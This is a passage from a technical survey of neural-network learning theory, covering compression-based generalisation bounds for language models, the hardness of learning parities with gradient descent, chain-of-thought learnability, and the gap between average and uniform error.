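C = (L(h)·ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ)) / D.

K is a finite set of candidate values for one of the proof's constants, and its contribution is negligible with billions of tokens. If we describe the model by rounding each of its N parameters to b bits, L(h) is N·b and C is approximately (N/D)·b·ln 2. The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss that this rounding causes.

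The loss variation Σ measures how far the losses on individual tokens depart from what the model's probabilities imply. For example, if a model gives probability 1/2 to each of two tokens, its loss is ln 2 whichever comes next, so this position adds nothing to Σ. The term √(2C) comes from smoothing, in which the proof mixes a small uniform probability into every prediction. Without smoothing, a model could give the correct token a probability near zero, and the loss would be enormous.

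Finzi and colleagues estimate that C is about 1/9 for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio of tokens to parameters is roughly the one that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

| Term | Approximate size in nats per token |
|---|---|
| C·ln V | 1.22 |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Loss variation, Σ·√C with Σ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
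| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The training loss of such a model is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees an expected loss of at most about 3.8. The typical probability given to the correct token is 1 in 7 at a loss of 2, 1 in 45 at a loss of 3.8, and 1 in 50,000 for random guessing, which has a loss of about 11. The bound therefore shows that the model has learned a great deal that holds beyond its sample, but it allows much worse performance than people observe. For models that see their data only a few times, the actual gap between expected loss and training loss is extremely small compared with the training loss.

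Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published the training data and versions of each model saved during training. Finzi and colleagues chose versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and rounded their weights to 4 bits. Rounding failed on the 12-billion-parameter model, so they left it out.

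The bound improved with size across the remaining models. The training loss fell, larger models lost less from rounding, and Σ fell towards about 0.27. That is higher than the 0.1 in the worked estimate, but the difference would add only about 0.06 nats. The two largest terms did not improve because they depend on C, which is the same for every model if b and N/D are fixed. With 4 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, they come to about 1.5 and 0.5 nats at any size. Reducing them requires a code whose length grows more slowly than the parameter count.

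### Coding the training run

An alternative to listing a model's weights is to describe how to train it. In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender uses its model to compress the first batch of data and sends the result. Both then train on that batch, which keeps their models identical, and repeat the process with the next batch. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained model, though the sender never sent any weights.

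The total message also includes the bits needed to encode the data. Suppose four batches take 10, 6, 4 and 3 million bits, and the final model could compress each of them to 3 million. The message has 23 million bits. Of these, 12 million seem to encode the data, leaving 11 million for what the model learned. Finzi and colleagues did this subtraction for the Pythia models and found that the remainder grew roughly as 600,000·√N bits.

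For a model with a billion parameters, the estimate is about 19 billion bits, much more than the 4 billion needed to store the weights at 4 bits each. But the estimate grows more slowly than the 4-bit storage size, and the two should be equal at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate is also not the length of a real code, because nobody can reconstruct the model from the remainder alone.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) solved both problems by having the model generate its own training data. The model they want to describe is called the student. A second model, the teacher, trains on real data and stays somewhat ahead of the student. The encoder and decoder start with the same untrained student and random seed.

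1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. The decoder can generate the same list because it has the same student and seed.
2. The encoder uses the teacher to accept one candidate, with a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The encoder records only the number of the accepted candidate.
4. Both sides train the student on that batch, so their copies remain identical.

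As an example of the acceptance rule, suppose the student's coin lands heads half the time and the teacher's lands heads three quarters of the time. If the encoder accepts every head and a third of the tails from the student's flips, the accepted flips contain three heads for every tail, which matches the teacher's distribution.

Encoding the number of the accepted candidate takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions, plus a small overhead. For a batch of 1,000 coin flips, the divergence is 189 bits and the overhead is about 20, whereas recording 1,000 particular flips from the teacher would take 811 bits. If the student and teacher agree, the encoder can always take the first candidate, which takes almost no bits. The total code length is therefore roughly the sum of these divergences during training, regardless of how many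 parameters the student has or how unpredictable the text is.

Nobody could encode a large model this way, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the divergence. The bound only requires that the code exists and that its length can be calculated. Qiu and colleagues draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

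### Shorter codes for larger models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on web text, greyscale images and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that they split into single characters. For models with 100 million parameters, the code length per token was 10 to 100 times shorter than with prequential coding.

Among models with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters trained on OpenWebText, larger ones also needed shorter codes to reach the smallest model's final loss. Averaging the predictions of more models, up to eight, shortened the code too. Some of the saving comes from computation, because decoding a large student takes more work, and the researchers think smaller models might compress further with help from larger ones. Even so, these experiments show that a network with more parameters hasn't necessarily learned a more complicated function.

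When the amount of data grew with the model, at 20 tokens per parameter, the code took around 1 bit per parameter, and this figure fell as a power of model size for all but the smallest models. With 1 bit per parameter, a vocabulary of 50,000 and Σ at 0.27, the bound gives a gap of about 0.7 nats per token, compared with 2.1 nats for 4-bit weights that lose nothing from rounding.

On OpenWebText, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats per character at 247 million parameters. This isn't comparable with the earlier estimate of 1.8 nats per token, because a token usually covers several characters and random guessing has a loss of 4.6 nats with a vocabulary of 96 characters, compared with 11 for tokens. From the formula, a gap of 0.26 implies a code of at most about half a bit per parameter, or roughly 15 megabytes for the whole model.

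The code length also reflects what a model has learned from its data. In a single pass over random strings, a model learned almost nothing and its code stayed short, even though the strings were full of information. The capacity experiments produced large figures with random data because the models saw the same sequences many times. When Qiu and colleagues repeated 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the code grew faster, and the bound was best after about one pass.

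### What the guarantee covers

The requential code describes the student, so the guarantee applies only to the student, not to the teacher or to a model trained in the usual way. Applying the method to an existing model would require training a student to imitate it, and the guarantee would still cover only the student. The code may also be longer than necessary, because it grows with every step even if the student later forgets what it learned early on.

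The bound applies to the average next-token loss on text from the same source as the training data, when the preceding text is fixed and only the next token is redrawn. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the link to whole new sequences needs more study, and that the quality of generated text may matter more than this loss.

The main difficulty for a parameter-count argument is that a language model's code length is known only after training. The 221-weight network's 1,768 bits were known before anyone collected an example, because they came from constructing the target. Nobody has constructed the target for a language model, and the code length depends on how far training has gone. A run that stops early has a short code and a high loss.

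After a training run, the bound can show that the run's D tokens were enough for a certain gap. It doesn't show that D tokens were necessary, since another learner might have found an equally good model with fewer. We also couldn't have used the bound before the run to decide how many tokens to collect. We could use the power law for code length to forecast the gap for a larger model if the law continues to hold and the training method and data stay similar. The forecast would also need a separate estimate of the training loss.

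### Prequential regret

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) returned to the simpler subtraction from prequential coding and applied it to image classifiers. The sender and receiver both have the images, so only the labels need coding. The prequential regret is the number of bits needed to send the labels while training, minus the number the final network would need for the same labels.

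Under one condition, the average regret is provably at least the description length of the trained weights. This length is measured with a code that gives short descriptions to weights that the training method is likely to produce from the training images. The condition is that the probability of the actual labels, among all the sets of labels that would have led to the same final weights, is no higher than the probability the trained network assigns to them.

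Yang and colleagues argue that this is typical because many sets of labels lead to the same weights. That seems doubtful for deterministic training at ordinary precision, where changing one label will usually change the weights at least slightly. When the weights reveal all the labels, the condition holds only if the network predicts every training label with probability 1.

Their generalisation bounds have a more serious problem. The proofs split a pool of examples at random into training and test sets, and they count the information needed to describe the split. Suppose a classifier is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. At least one split produces this result, so its probability is at least one divided by the number of possible splits. The bound for deterministic training can rule out only less likely results, so it always allows every test prediction to be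 wrong. Counting the information in the split also makes the bound for randomised training uninformative.

The more useful results come from experiments on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes, weight penalties and other settings. The regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training performance, for both loss and error. An estimate of how much information the weights held about the sample had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error. The best competing measure, which also used the network's internal activations, reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error.

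Part of this success comes from how the regret is calculated. The network codes each block of labels before training on it, so the prequential code length is a sum of losses on new examples. Subtracting the final training loss gives the regret, which is therefore roughly a generalisation gap measured during training. This means the regret can help compare training runs without a separate test set, but its correlation with the gap is weak evidence that short descriptions cause good generalisation. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested it on language models.

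## Checking whether training can find the small representation

The usual training methods sometimes fail to find weights that fit the sample, even when a small network can compute the target function and a small sample is enough to identify it. The standard example is a parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of its n input bits are 1.

### Finding the subset by elimination

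The 441-parameter network that computes the parity of all 20 bits can also compute the parity of any subset, because setting a bit's weights to zero leaves that bit out. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) show in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a ReLU network can compute the parity of a subset of k bits with k + 1 hidden units and moderate weights.

Very few examples are enough to single out one of the 2^n subsets. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong subset fits m uniformly random examples with probability 2^(−m). By the union bound, the chance that any wrong subset fits n + 7 examples is below 2^n · 2^(−n−7), or 1/128. For 20 bits, 27 examples therefore identify the subset with more than 99% confidence.

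A fast algorithm can then find it. Let vᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. Each example gives an equation in these unknowns, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Here are four examples for n = 4:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | v₁ + v₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | v₂ + v₃ = 1 |
| 1110 | 0 | v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0 |
| 0011 | 0 | v₃ + v₄ = 0 |

Adding the first and third equations cancels v₁ and v₂ and leaves v₃ = 1. The second equation then gives v₂ = 0, the first gives v₁ = 1 and the fourth gives v₄ = 1, so the subset contains bits 1, 3 and 4. This method, Gaussian elimination, takes on the order of n³ steps.

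Elimination needs exact labels. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, 20 equations are all correct only 36% of the time, and adding equations together combines their errors. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers believe any method for finding k relevant bits among n from noisy labels takes a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this difficulty.

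### What the gradient contains

Gradient descent works out how a small change to each weight would alter the average loss, rather than solving equations. When the target is a parity, these changes in average loss contain almost no information about which input bits it depends on. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives a short proof.

Write bits and labels as +1 and −1, so that the parity of a subset S is the product χ_S(x) of the inputs in S. If the network's output is p(x) and the loss is ½(p(x) − χ_S(x))², the gradient for a weight w is

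E[p(x)·g(x)] − E[χ_S(x)·g(x)], where g = ∂p/∂w.

The first term is the same for every subset. Only the second term, the correlation between g and the parity, depends on S.

Two different parities are uncorrelated because their product, the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The 2^n parities are therefore perpendicular axes in a space of 2^n dimensions, so the squares of g's correlations with them add up to E[g²] and average E[g²]/2^n. For a randomly chosen subset, the typical signal in the gradient is thus only 2^(−n/2) times the typical size of g, whatever the architecture and the current weights.

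The error of an average over m examples shrinks as 1/√m, so measuring a signal this small takes about 2^n examples.

| Bits | Examples that identify the subset | Signal relative to g | Examples needed to measure the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 0.03 | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 27 | 0.001 | about 1 million |
| 30 | 37 | 0.00003 | about 1 billion |
| 60 | 67 | 0.000000001 | about 10^18 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with ten hidden ReLUs per input bit. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the number of bits rose, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

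The proof averages over subsets, so it does not rule out learning one particular parity, such as the parity of all n bits, which an algorithm could learn by always returning it. Shoshani and Shamir therefore studied fixed parities, using ReLU networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed starting weights and a little random noise at every step. They proved that the correlation between the network's output and the label stays below e^(−k/18) with high probability unless the number of steps is exponential in the subset size k. Some weight settings have a useful gradient, for example when a unit gives equal weight to exactly the right bits, but random weights almost never come near them. Because the theorem's constants are weak, it guarantees nothing for a million steps unless k is at least about 250, so it does not explain the failures at 30 bits.

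Training can fail to find a small representation for reasons other than bad local minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, which combine signals by multiplication along the branches of a tree and can compute every parity. They proved that every local minimum that meets a minimum-norm condition is a global minimum. But training can slow down near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat but falls in some direction. For parity on n bits, they found a saddle of order at least n/2 at a half-learned solution. With 20 bits, a step of length 0.1 from that point lowers the loss by at most about 10^(−10).

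### Statistical-query dimension

A statistical-query algorithm learns from averages over the data, without access to individual examples. It submits a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of q with an error of up to τ, the tolerance. Gradient descent on the average loss is an algorithm of this kind if its gradients have errors of about τ.

For a given input distribution, the statistical-query dimension of a class is the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all below 1/d in absolute value. For parities of n uniformly random bits, it is 2^n because every pair of distinct parities is uncorrelated, while the VC dimension is only n.

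*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large statistical-query dimension d makes learning slow. Suppose an adversary answers every query q with the average q would have if the labels were random. That answer is within the tolerance τ for every target whose correlation with a certain function derived from q is below τ. Since the d targets are nearly uncorrelated, at most 2/(τ² − 1/d) of them can have a correlation of τ or more with any one function. Each query therefore rules out at most that many targets, and ruling out half of them takes about dτ²/4 queries. Until then, no single hypothesis does noticeably better than guessing on most of the remaining targets. By contrast, one labelled example rules out about half of the remaining parities.

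A larger version of the 221-weight network, with 100 inputs and 50 hidden threshold units, has 5,101 parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the counting bound gives about 283,000 examples for 10% error. This network can compute every parity of up to 50 of its inputs, so its statistical-query dimension is above 2^99 when the inputs are uniformly random bits. With a tolerance of 0.001, roughly the accuracy of an average over a million examples, a statistical-query algorithm needs more than 10^23 queries.

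The dimension is much smaller if the hidden subset has only a few bits. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, and gradient training can learn these parities. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) shows that finding the subset may still take a larger network than computing its parity. A network can compute a parity of k bits with on the order of k hidden units. Whether training finds the bits depends on the network's effective width at the start of training, which is the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all the hidden units.

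The result covers learners that leave the first layer unchanged whenever all its measured gradients are zero. If the starting weights are not negative, the effective width multiplied by the number of fresh examples must reach the order of n^(k−1), ignoring logarithms. With constant factors of 1, finding k = 3 bits out of n = 50 takes 250 examples at an effective width of 10 and 25 at an effective width of 100. Extra hidden units can therefore help training even if the finished network does not need them.

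### Weak approximation by simpler models

Malach and colleagues also relate learnability to what simpler models can do. They say that a class of functions weakly approximates a set of targets if, for every target, the class contains a function that beats a constant guess by at least one over a polynomial. This is a very low standard, since 51% accuracy would meet it.

One of their theorems concerns gradient descent on deep networks. It assumes exact gradients of the average loss, inputs spread uniformly over a cube of fixed dimension, and a standard random initialisation. If three-layer ReLU networks cannot weakly approximate the targets, even with a super-polynomial number of units, then gradient descent barely lowers the loss of a polynomial-size deep network in any polynomial number of steps. This holds even if the deep network could represent the targets exactly.

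The proof again uses g, the derivative of the output with respect to one weight. Near a standard initialisation, g changes only gradually as the input changes, and three-layer networks can approximate any such function on the cube. If the target were correlated with g, it would also be correlated with the three-layer network that approximates g, which the assumption rules out. So every component of the gradient is tiny. The weights hardly move, and the same argument applies at the next step.

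Telgarsky's sawtooth meets the theorem's condition. The target alternates between +1 and −1 on 2^20 equal intervals, and 20 stacked tents with 140 parameters can reproduce the pattern. Suppose the slope of g is at most L. The target is +1 on one interval and −1 on the next, so their contributions to its correlation with g cancel except for the change in g between them, which is at most L/2^20. Over the whole range, the correlation is at most L/2^21, or about half a millionth of L. Ordinary gradient descent therefore gets almost no information about where the 140-parameter solution is.

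The theorem's proof requires smooth activations, although Malach and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to ReLUs. The width of the three-layer network grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the theorem is useful only for a fixed number of inputs and extremely steep targets. It also does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a few random examples.

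They also prove that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can weakly learn a class of targets if and only if some kernel class weakly approximates it. They define a kernel class as a set of weighted sums, with bounded weights, of polynomially many functions chosen before any data is seen.

If the fixed functions weakly approximate every target, each target has a noticeable correlation with at least one of them. The learner can query these correlations one at a time and return the function with the largest. Conversely, if learning is possible, the statistical-query dimension d must be polynomial, and a largest set of nearly uncorrelated targets can serve as the fixed functions. Every other target has a correlation of about 1/d with at least one function in this set, because otherwise it could be added to the set. Parities fail the condition because a polynomial list of functions can have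 noticeable correlations with only a tiny share of the parities.

The theorem covers only weak learning, so a deep network may still become far more accurate than any kernel class. This possibility seems to remain for the target functions that Eldan and Shamir used to separate two-layer from three-layer networks. Malach and colleagues note that two-layer networks appear to approximate these functions weakly, and leave open whether training a deeper network can learn them accurately.

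### Limits on every learner

Some hardness results also apply to training methods that don't use gradients. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that fitting a sample with a network of only two hidden units is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of search problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) that the problem remains NP-hard even if a network of the same kind produced the labels.

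This result concerns the hardest samples and a learner limited to two hidden units. It need not apply to a learner with more units. For example, the network with 2n + d parameters that fits any labels on n examples is easy to construct, though it may predict badly on new inputs.

Cryptography gives limits that a larger network cannot avoid, as in Valiant's example of a cipher with a 128-bit key. Kearns and Valiant, and later Klivans and Sherstov, showed that if certain encryption methods are secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function that a polynomial-size network can compute. In public-key encryption, an attacker can encrypt random messages with the published key to produce any number of examples, each pairing an encrypted message with one bit of the original. A fairly small network with the secret key built in can compute that bit, but a learner that predicted it well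 from the examples would break the encryption.

Parity is different because Gaussian elimination solves it. Its difficulty therefore shows a weakness only of methods that use averages. Both results concern the hardest functions in a large class, so neither implies that a typical practical task is hard.

### Building another algorithm into the network

The gradient from a single example can contain much more information than the average gradient over many examples. In the parity problem, each example gives an exact equation, and averaging loses it. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent can use this information. For any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, there is a polynomial-size network that reaches almost the same accuracy when trained on one example at a time. The network's starting weights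 can be computed in polynomial time and do not depend on the target.

The wiring and starting weights make the network simulate the other algorithm, and the training updates store the data the algorithm needs. For parities, the network can simulate Gaussian elimination. Abbe and Sandon also proved that, for large enough n, gradient descent on the full average loss fails on parities if the gradients contain even exponentially small noise and the number of steps is below 2^(n/10).

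Abbe and colleagues worked out what happens between these two cases. Let b be the number of examples in each batch and ρ the rounding error in the gradient. If b·ρ is below 1/8, suitably designed networks can imitate any learner that uses examples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², stochastic gradient descent can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm. With batches of 256 examples, imitation is possible if the rounding error is below 1/2,048, and at that precision the statistical-query limit applies only to batches of many millions. Statistical-query lower bounds therefore do not prove that ordinary stochastic training must fail.

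This helps little in practice, because anyone who can build elimination into the starting weights already knows the method and could run it on the data. The results do show that a proof that stochastic gradient descent fails has to assume something about the architecture and the starting weights, but not that an ordinary network with random weights will learn parities. Networks built this way also cannot break secure encryption, because they run only efficient algorithms.

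### Targets that reveal their parts

Ordinary training provably works for some large families of targets. A multi-index target depends on its d inputs only through a few hidden directions, so it has the form g(Ux), where the matrix U has r rows. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies normally distributed inputs and polynomials g, with r and the degree of g fixed. It proves that, under some further conditions, a two-layer network trained one layer at a time reaches a vanishing error with about d examples and d² computing time, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. No method could succeed if the number of examples grew more slowly than d.

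Early in training, each step roughly multiplies a hidden unit's weights by a matrix computed from the data. The matrix stretches the hidden directions more than it stretches sampling noise, so the directions stand out more from the noise with each step. Training of the first layer therefore has to stop at an intermediate time, when the noise is no longer large but before all the units point in the strongest direction and lose the others.

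To see why such targets are easier than parities, suppose the label is y = x₁x₂x₃. If the inputs are random signs, y² is always 1, so it carries no information about them. If they are normally distributed, the average of y²xᵢ² is 3 for each of the three relevant inputs and 1 for every other input, so the learner can identify each relevant input separately. The theorem requires the loss function to extract second-order information of this kind about every hidden direction. It does not cover targets with a "generative staircase", where, roughly, some directions can be detected only after the learner has found others.

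A different input distribution can also make parities easier to learn. If each bit is 1 with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, the average product of a three-bit parity with a relevant bit, both written as signs, is 0.25, compared with about 0.06 for an irrelevant bit. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) reports experiments on the parity of three hidden variables, with observed inputs that form clusters. Once there were enough observed inputs, adding more hardly changed the number of examples needed.

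Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proves that a residual network trained layer by layer can learn much deeper targets, but every training example must come with many labels, not only the final one. The labels form a hierarchy that the learner does not know. The simplest labels depend on the input through a low-degree polynomial, and each of the others depends in the same way on simpler labels. In an image, the labels might be dark regions, then wheels and windows, then cars. The network, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, can learn all the labels. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of labels and 1/ε if the degree is fixed.

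A parity of 20 known bits fits this model if every example also gives the parity of the first two bits, the first three, and so on. Each label then depends on only two simpler ones. More generally, Daniely shows how to turn any polynomial-size circuit into a learnable hierarchy with the circuit's output as one of the labels. This does not contradict the cryptographic results, because the extra labels reveal what happens inside the circuit.

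Daniely suggests that people provide such hierarchies unintentionally, since the internet contains labels for both simple and complex ideas. In a simplified model, the labels are random majority votes over parts of a teacher's internal computation, and enough of these labels form a suitable hierarchy. This result makes the idea plausible but is not evidence that real datasets have this structure. Daniely also notes that real training examples usually have only one of the labels that apply to them, while the theorem requires all of them.

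### Training on intermediate steps

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured how much intermediate labels can help. Each input was a set of k images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. One network trained on this label alone for 20,000 steps. Another also learned the slope of each line as an intermediate label and trained for 2,500 steps. Training on the final label alone was much slower, and for larger k it made no progress.

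Language models can get the same kind of help from worked solutions, because they learn to predict every token in a sequence. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that with suitable worked solutions, even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently. A linear rule cannot compute the XOR of two bits x and y directly, but it can first write down a = AND(x, y) and then output 1 if x + y − 2a is at least 1. The parity of 20 bits takes 19 XORs of this kind, each written as two tokens, so 38 tokens are enough, and every token is a linear threshold function of earlier ones.

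Learning the chain splits into 38 ordinary learning problems, each with its correct answers in the training data. To keep the chance of any mistake below ε, Malach requires each of T steps to have an error of at most ε/T. If the required sample size grows as 1/ε, this stricter limit multiplies the sample size by T. More powerful predictors can use shorter chains, and Malach shows that on the order of log n intermediate tokens can be enough for parities of n bits. In an experiment, a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked solutions, with results comparable to those of a transformer with 7 billion parameters.

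In Malach's construction, each position in the chain can have its own rule. Joshi and colleagues instead reuse one rule at every step. They describe a simple class of such rules that can also express any computation, and learning this class is computationally tractable when the training data includes the steps.

These results require someone to supply the steps, and the steps must be easy to learn. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) notes that learning from full chains is at least as hard as learning to predict a single token with the same class of rules, so a worked solution does not make a problem tractable if one of its steps is as hard as breaking a cipher.

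### Signs of trouble in practice

Before training, one can check whether finding part of the solution would improve predictions. For a majority vote of 21 random bits, each bit agrees with the label 59% of the time, so a learner can improve by adding one bit at a time. For a parity of 20 random bits, a guess based on 19 of the bits is correct only half the time, the same as a guess based on none.

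Models that take little compute to train can serve as a rough test. If linear models, small shallow networks and standard fixed features all fail to beat guessing on new data, the target may lack any partial signal. The theorems of Malach and colleagues make such a failure a reasonable warning, though no one can try every simple model. Even if one of these models beats guessing, a large network may still not become accurate.

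A training loss that stays at its starting value is a warning sign. For two equally common labels and a loss of −ln of the predicted probability, that value is usually about ln 2, or 0.69. Repeating the run with shuffled labels provides a useful comparison. If the losses on new examples look similar in both runs, the network has not yet learned anything useful from the labels. Abbe and Sandon use a similar comparison with random labels in their proof.

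Training can be making progress while the loss is flat. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of 2 to 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved each problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. In most cases the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. The weights were moving towards the relevant bits during that time, but neither the loss nor the error showed it.

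Training on smaller versions of the task can help distinguish a long plateau from one that is too long to wait out. Suppose that going from 10 to 20 inputs multiplies the number of training steps by 8. If the number of steps grows as a power of the input size, going from 20 to 40 inputs will multiply it by 8 again. If the first increase is instead a factor of 1,000 and the growth is exponential, the next will be a factor of a million. Barak and colleagues found that the power rose on larger problems, so the predicted factor of 8 may be too low.

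## Accuracy on average and accuracy on every input

The counting bound and the VC bounds limit a network's average error over the training distribution, but not its error on any particular input. If the network has to be accurate on every input, it may need far more examples, even if the learner has unlimited computing power.

The 221-weight network needs far more examples to be right on every input than to be right on most of them. A single threshold unit can output 1 on exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 bits and 0 on all the others. It needs a weight of +1 for each bit that should be 1, a weight of −1 for each other bit, and a threshold equal to the number of 1s. The network can therefore compute every function of this kind, as well as the function that is always 0. If every label in the sample is 0, the target could still be 1 on any input the sample lacks. To be certain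 of every answer, the learner has to see all 1,048,576 inputs, whereas about 12,300 random examples are enough for 90% accuracy with 8-bit weights.

### The naive count

When inputs are real numbers, no sample can include them all. To expect a small uniform error, we need a reason to believe that a function that fits the samples is also close to the target between them.

Suppose that for every n, some network with n parameters approximates the target with uniform error at most n^(−α). The larger α is, the faster the error falls as the network grows. It seems natural that n samples should determine n parameters and so also give an error of about n^(−α). With α = 2, for example, 100 samples would give an error of about 0.0001.

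This reasoning works for polynomials. A polynomial of degree below n has n coefficients, and n exact samples determine all of them. Such a polynomial cannot be 0 at all n sample points and large in between, because a nonzero one has fewer than n zeros. If the target is only close to a polynomial, the sample points also have to be well placed, since interpolating at equally spaced points can greatly magnify small discrepancies.

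Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, point out that the parameter count also correctly predicts sample complexity for polynomials with d inputs. A polynomial of degree k has on the order of k^d coefficients. If the target is smooth enough for the error to fall as k^(−r), the error falls as n^(−r/d) in the number of coefficients n, and the best methods achieve the same rate in the number of samples. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, add trigonometric polynomials and certain kernel methods to the cases where the count is right, though it is wrong for ReLU networks.

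### A spike between the samples

Three ReLUs can produce a narrow spike. If ρ(z) is the output of a ReLU whose weighted sum is z, the function

ρ(x − y + w) − 2ρ(x − y) + ρ(x − y − w)

is 0 up to y − w, rises to a height of w at y, falls back to 0 at y + w and stays there. It takes 10 parameters.

For any n sample points between 0 and 1, some input y is at least 1/(2n) away from all of them. Intervals reaching less than 1/(2n) on either side of each point have a total length below 1, so they cannot cover the whole range. A spike centred at y with w = 1/(2n) is therefore 0 at every sample point.

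This spike is only half as high as it is wide, but extra layers can make it taller. Each layer with one ReLU and a weight of 2 doubles the height and adds two parameters, the weight and a threshold. With 1,000 samples, 11 such layers raise the height from w = 0.0005 to 1.024. The full network has 32 parameters, none larger than 2 in absolute value.

Changing the sign of the last weight turns the spike upside down. Both versions give 0 on every sample, so the learner must return the same function for both. At y, that function is wrong by at least 1.024 for one of them. Yet a learner that always outputs 0 has a mean absolute error of about 0.0005 on either target.

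With k doubling layers and n samples, the uniform error is at least 2^k/(2n) for some target. Reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 10,240 samples when k is 11 and about 10.5 million when k is 21, although the network grows only from 32 parameters to 52.

The spike is harmful because it is steep. In *Approximation of Functions*, Krieg and Ullrich (2026) analyze the case where the learner knows that the target's slope never exceeds 1, with inputs on a circle of length 1 so that there are no endpoints. Each sample limits the target to a cone that widens with distance from the sample. The best guess at any input is halfway between the lowest and highest values that all the cones allow. With n equally spaced samples, the largest possible error is 1/(2n) and the largest possible mean error is 1/(4n), so the two errors differ by only a factor of two.

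If the weights have no size limit, no number of samples is enough to guarantee accuracy on every input. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite set of inputs, there are two different ReLU networks with three hidden units that agree on all of them. The paper also shows that average accuracy is much easier to guarantee. For networks with q parameters and L layers, and with inputs and weights in a bounded range, order L·q·ln q random samples are enough to make the root-mean-square error small.

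Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, prove a similar negative result for networks with no redundant hidden units. They also show that if one of these networks is known, a finite set of inputs can distinguish it from every other network of the same size. The learner cannot use such a set because choosing it requires knowing the target.

### Rates in parameters and rates in samples

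Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter found in experiments that trained networks generally do not reach the accuracy that approximation theory shows is possible for networks of their size. They called this the theory-to-practice gap. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that such a gap exists for every method that learns from samples.

They studied all targets that ReLU networks with n nonzero weights can approximate with error n^(−α), for every n. If the weights have a fixed size limit and the networks have at most L layers, where L is 3 or more, the best possible uniform error after N samples falls as N^(−β), with

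β = (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋).

No matter how large α is, β stays below 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. If the number of layers has no limit, β is 0, so no power of N describes the improvement.

For example, with 10 inputs, three layers and α = 4, β is 0.08. Making the network ten times larger can reduce the error 10,000-fold, but using ten times as many samples reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of only 1.2. Reducing the guaranteed error tenfold requires about 3 trillion times as many samples. Grohs and Voigtlaender note that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, does not remove the problem.

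Their result for the root-mean-square error is milder. The rate can be at most 3/2, and for large α some method achieves a rate close to 1/2. Grohs and colleagues later improved the upper limit and extended it to a whole family of error measures, the L^p norms. For a learned function h and a target f on the unit cube, the L^p error is

(∫ |h(x) − f(x)|^p dx)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the mean absolute error, and with p = 2 it is the root-mean-square error. As p increases, large errors count for more, and p = ∞ gives the largest error. If h is wrong by 1 on one input in 10,000 and exact elsewhere, the L¹ error is 0.0001, the L² error is 0.01, the L⁴ error is 0.1 and the L^∞ error is 1.

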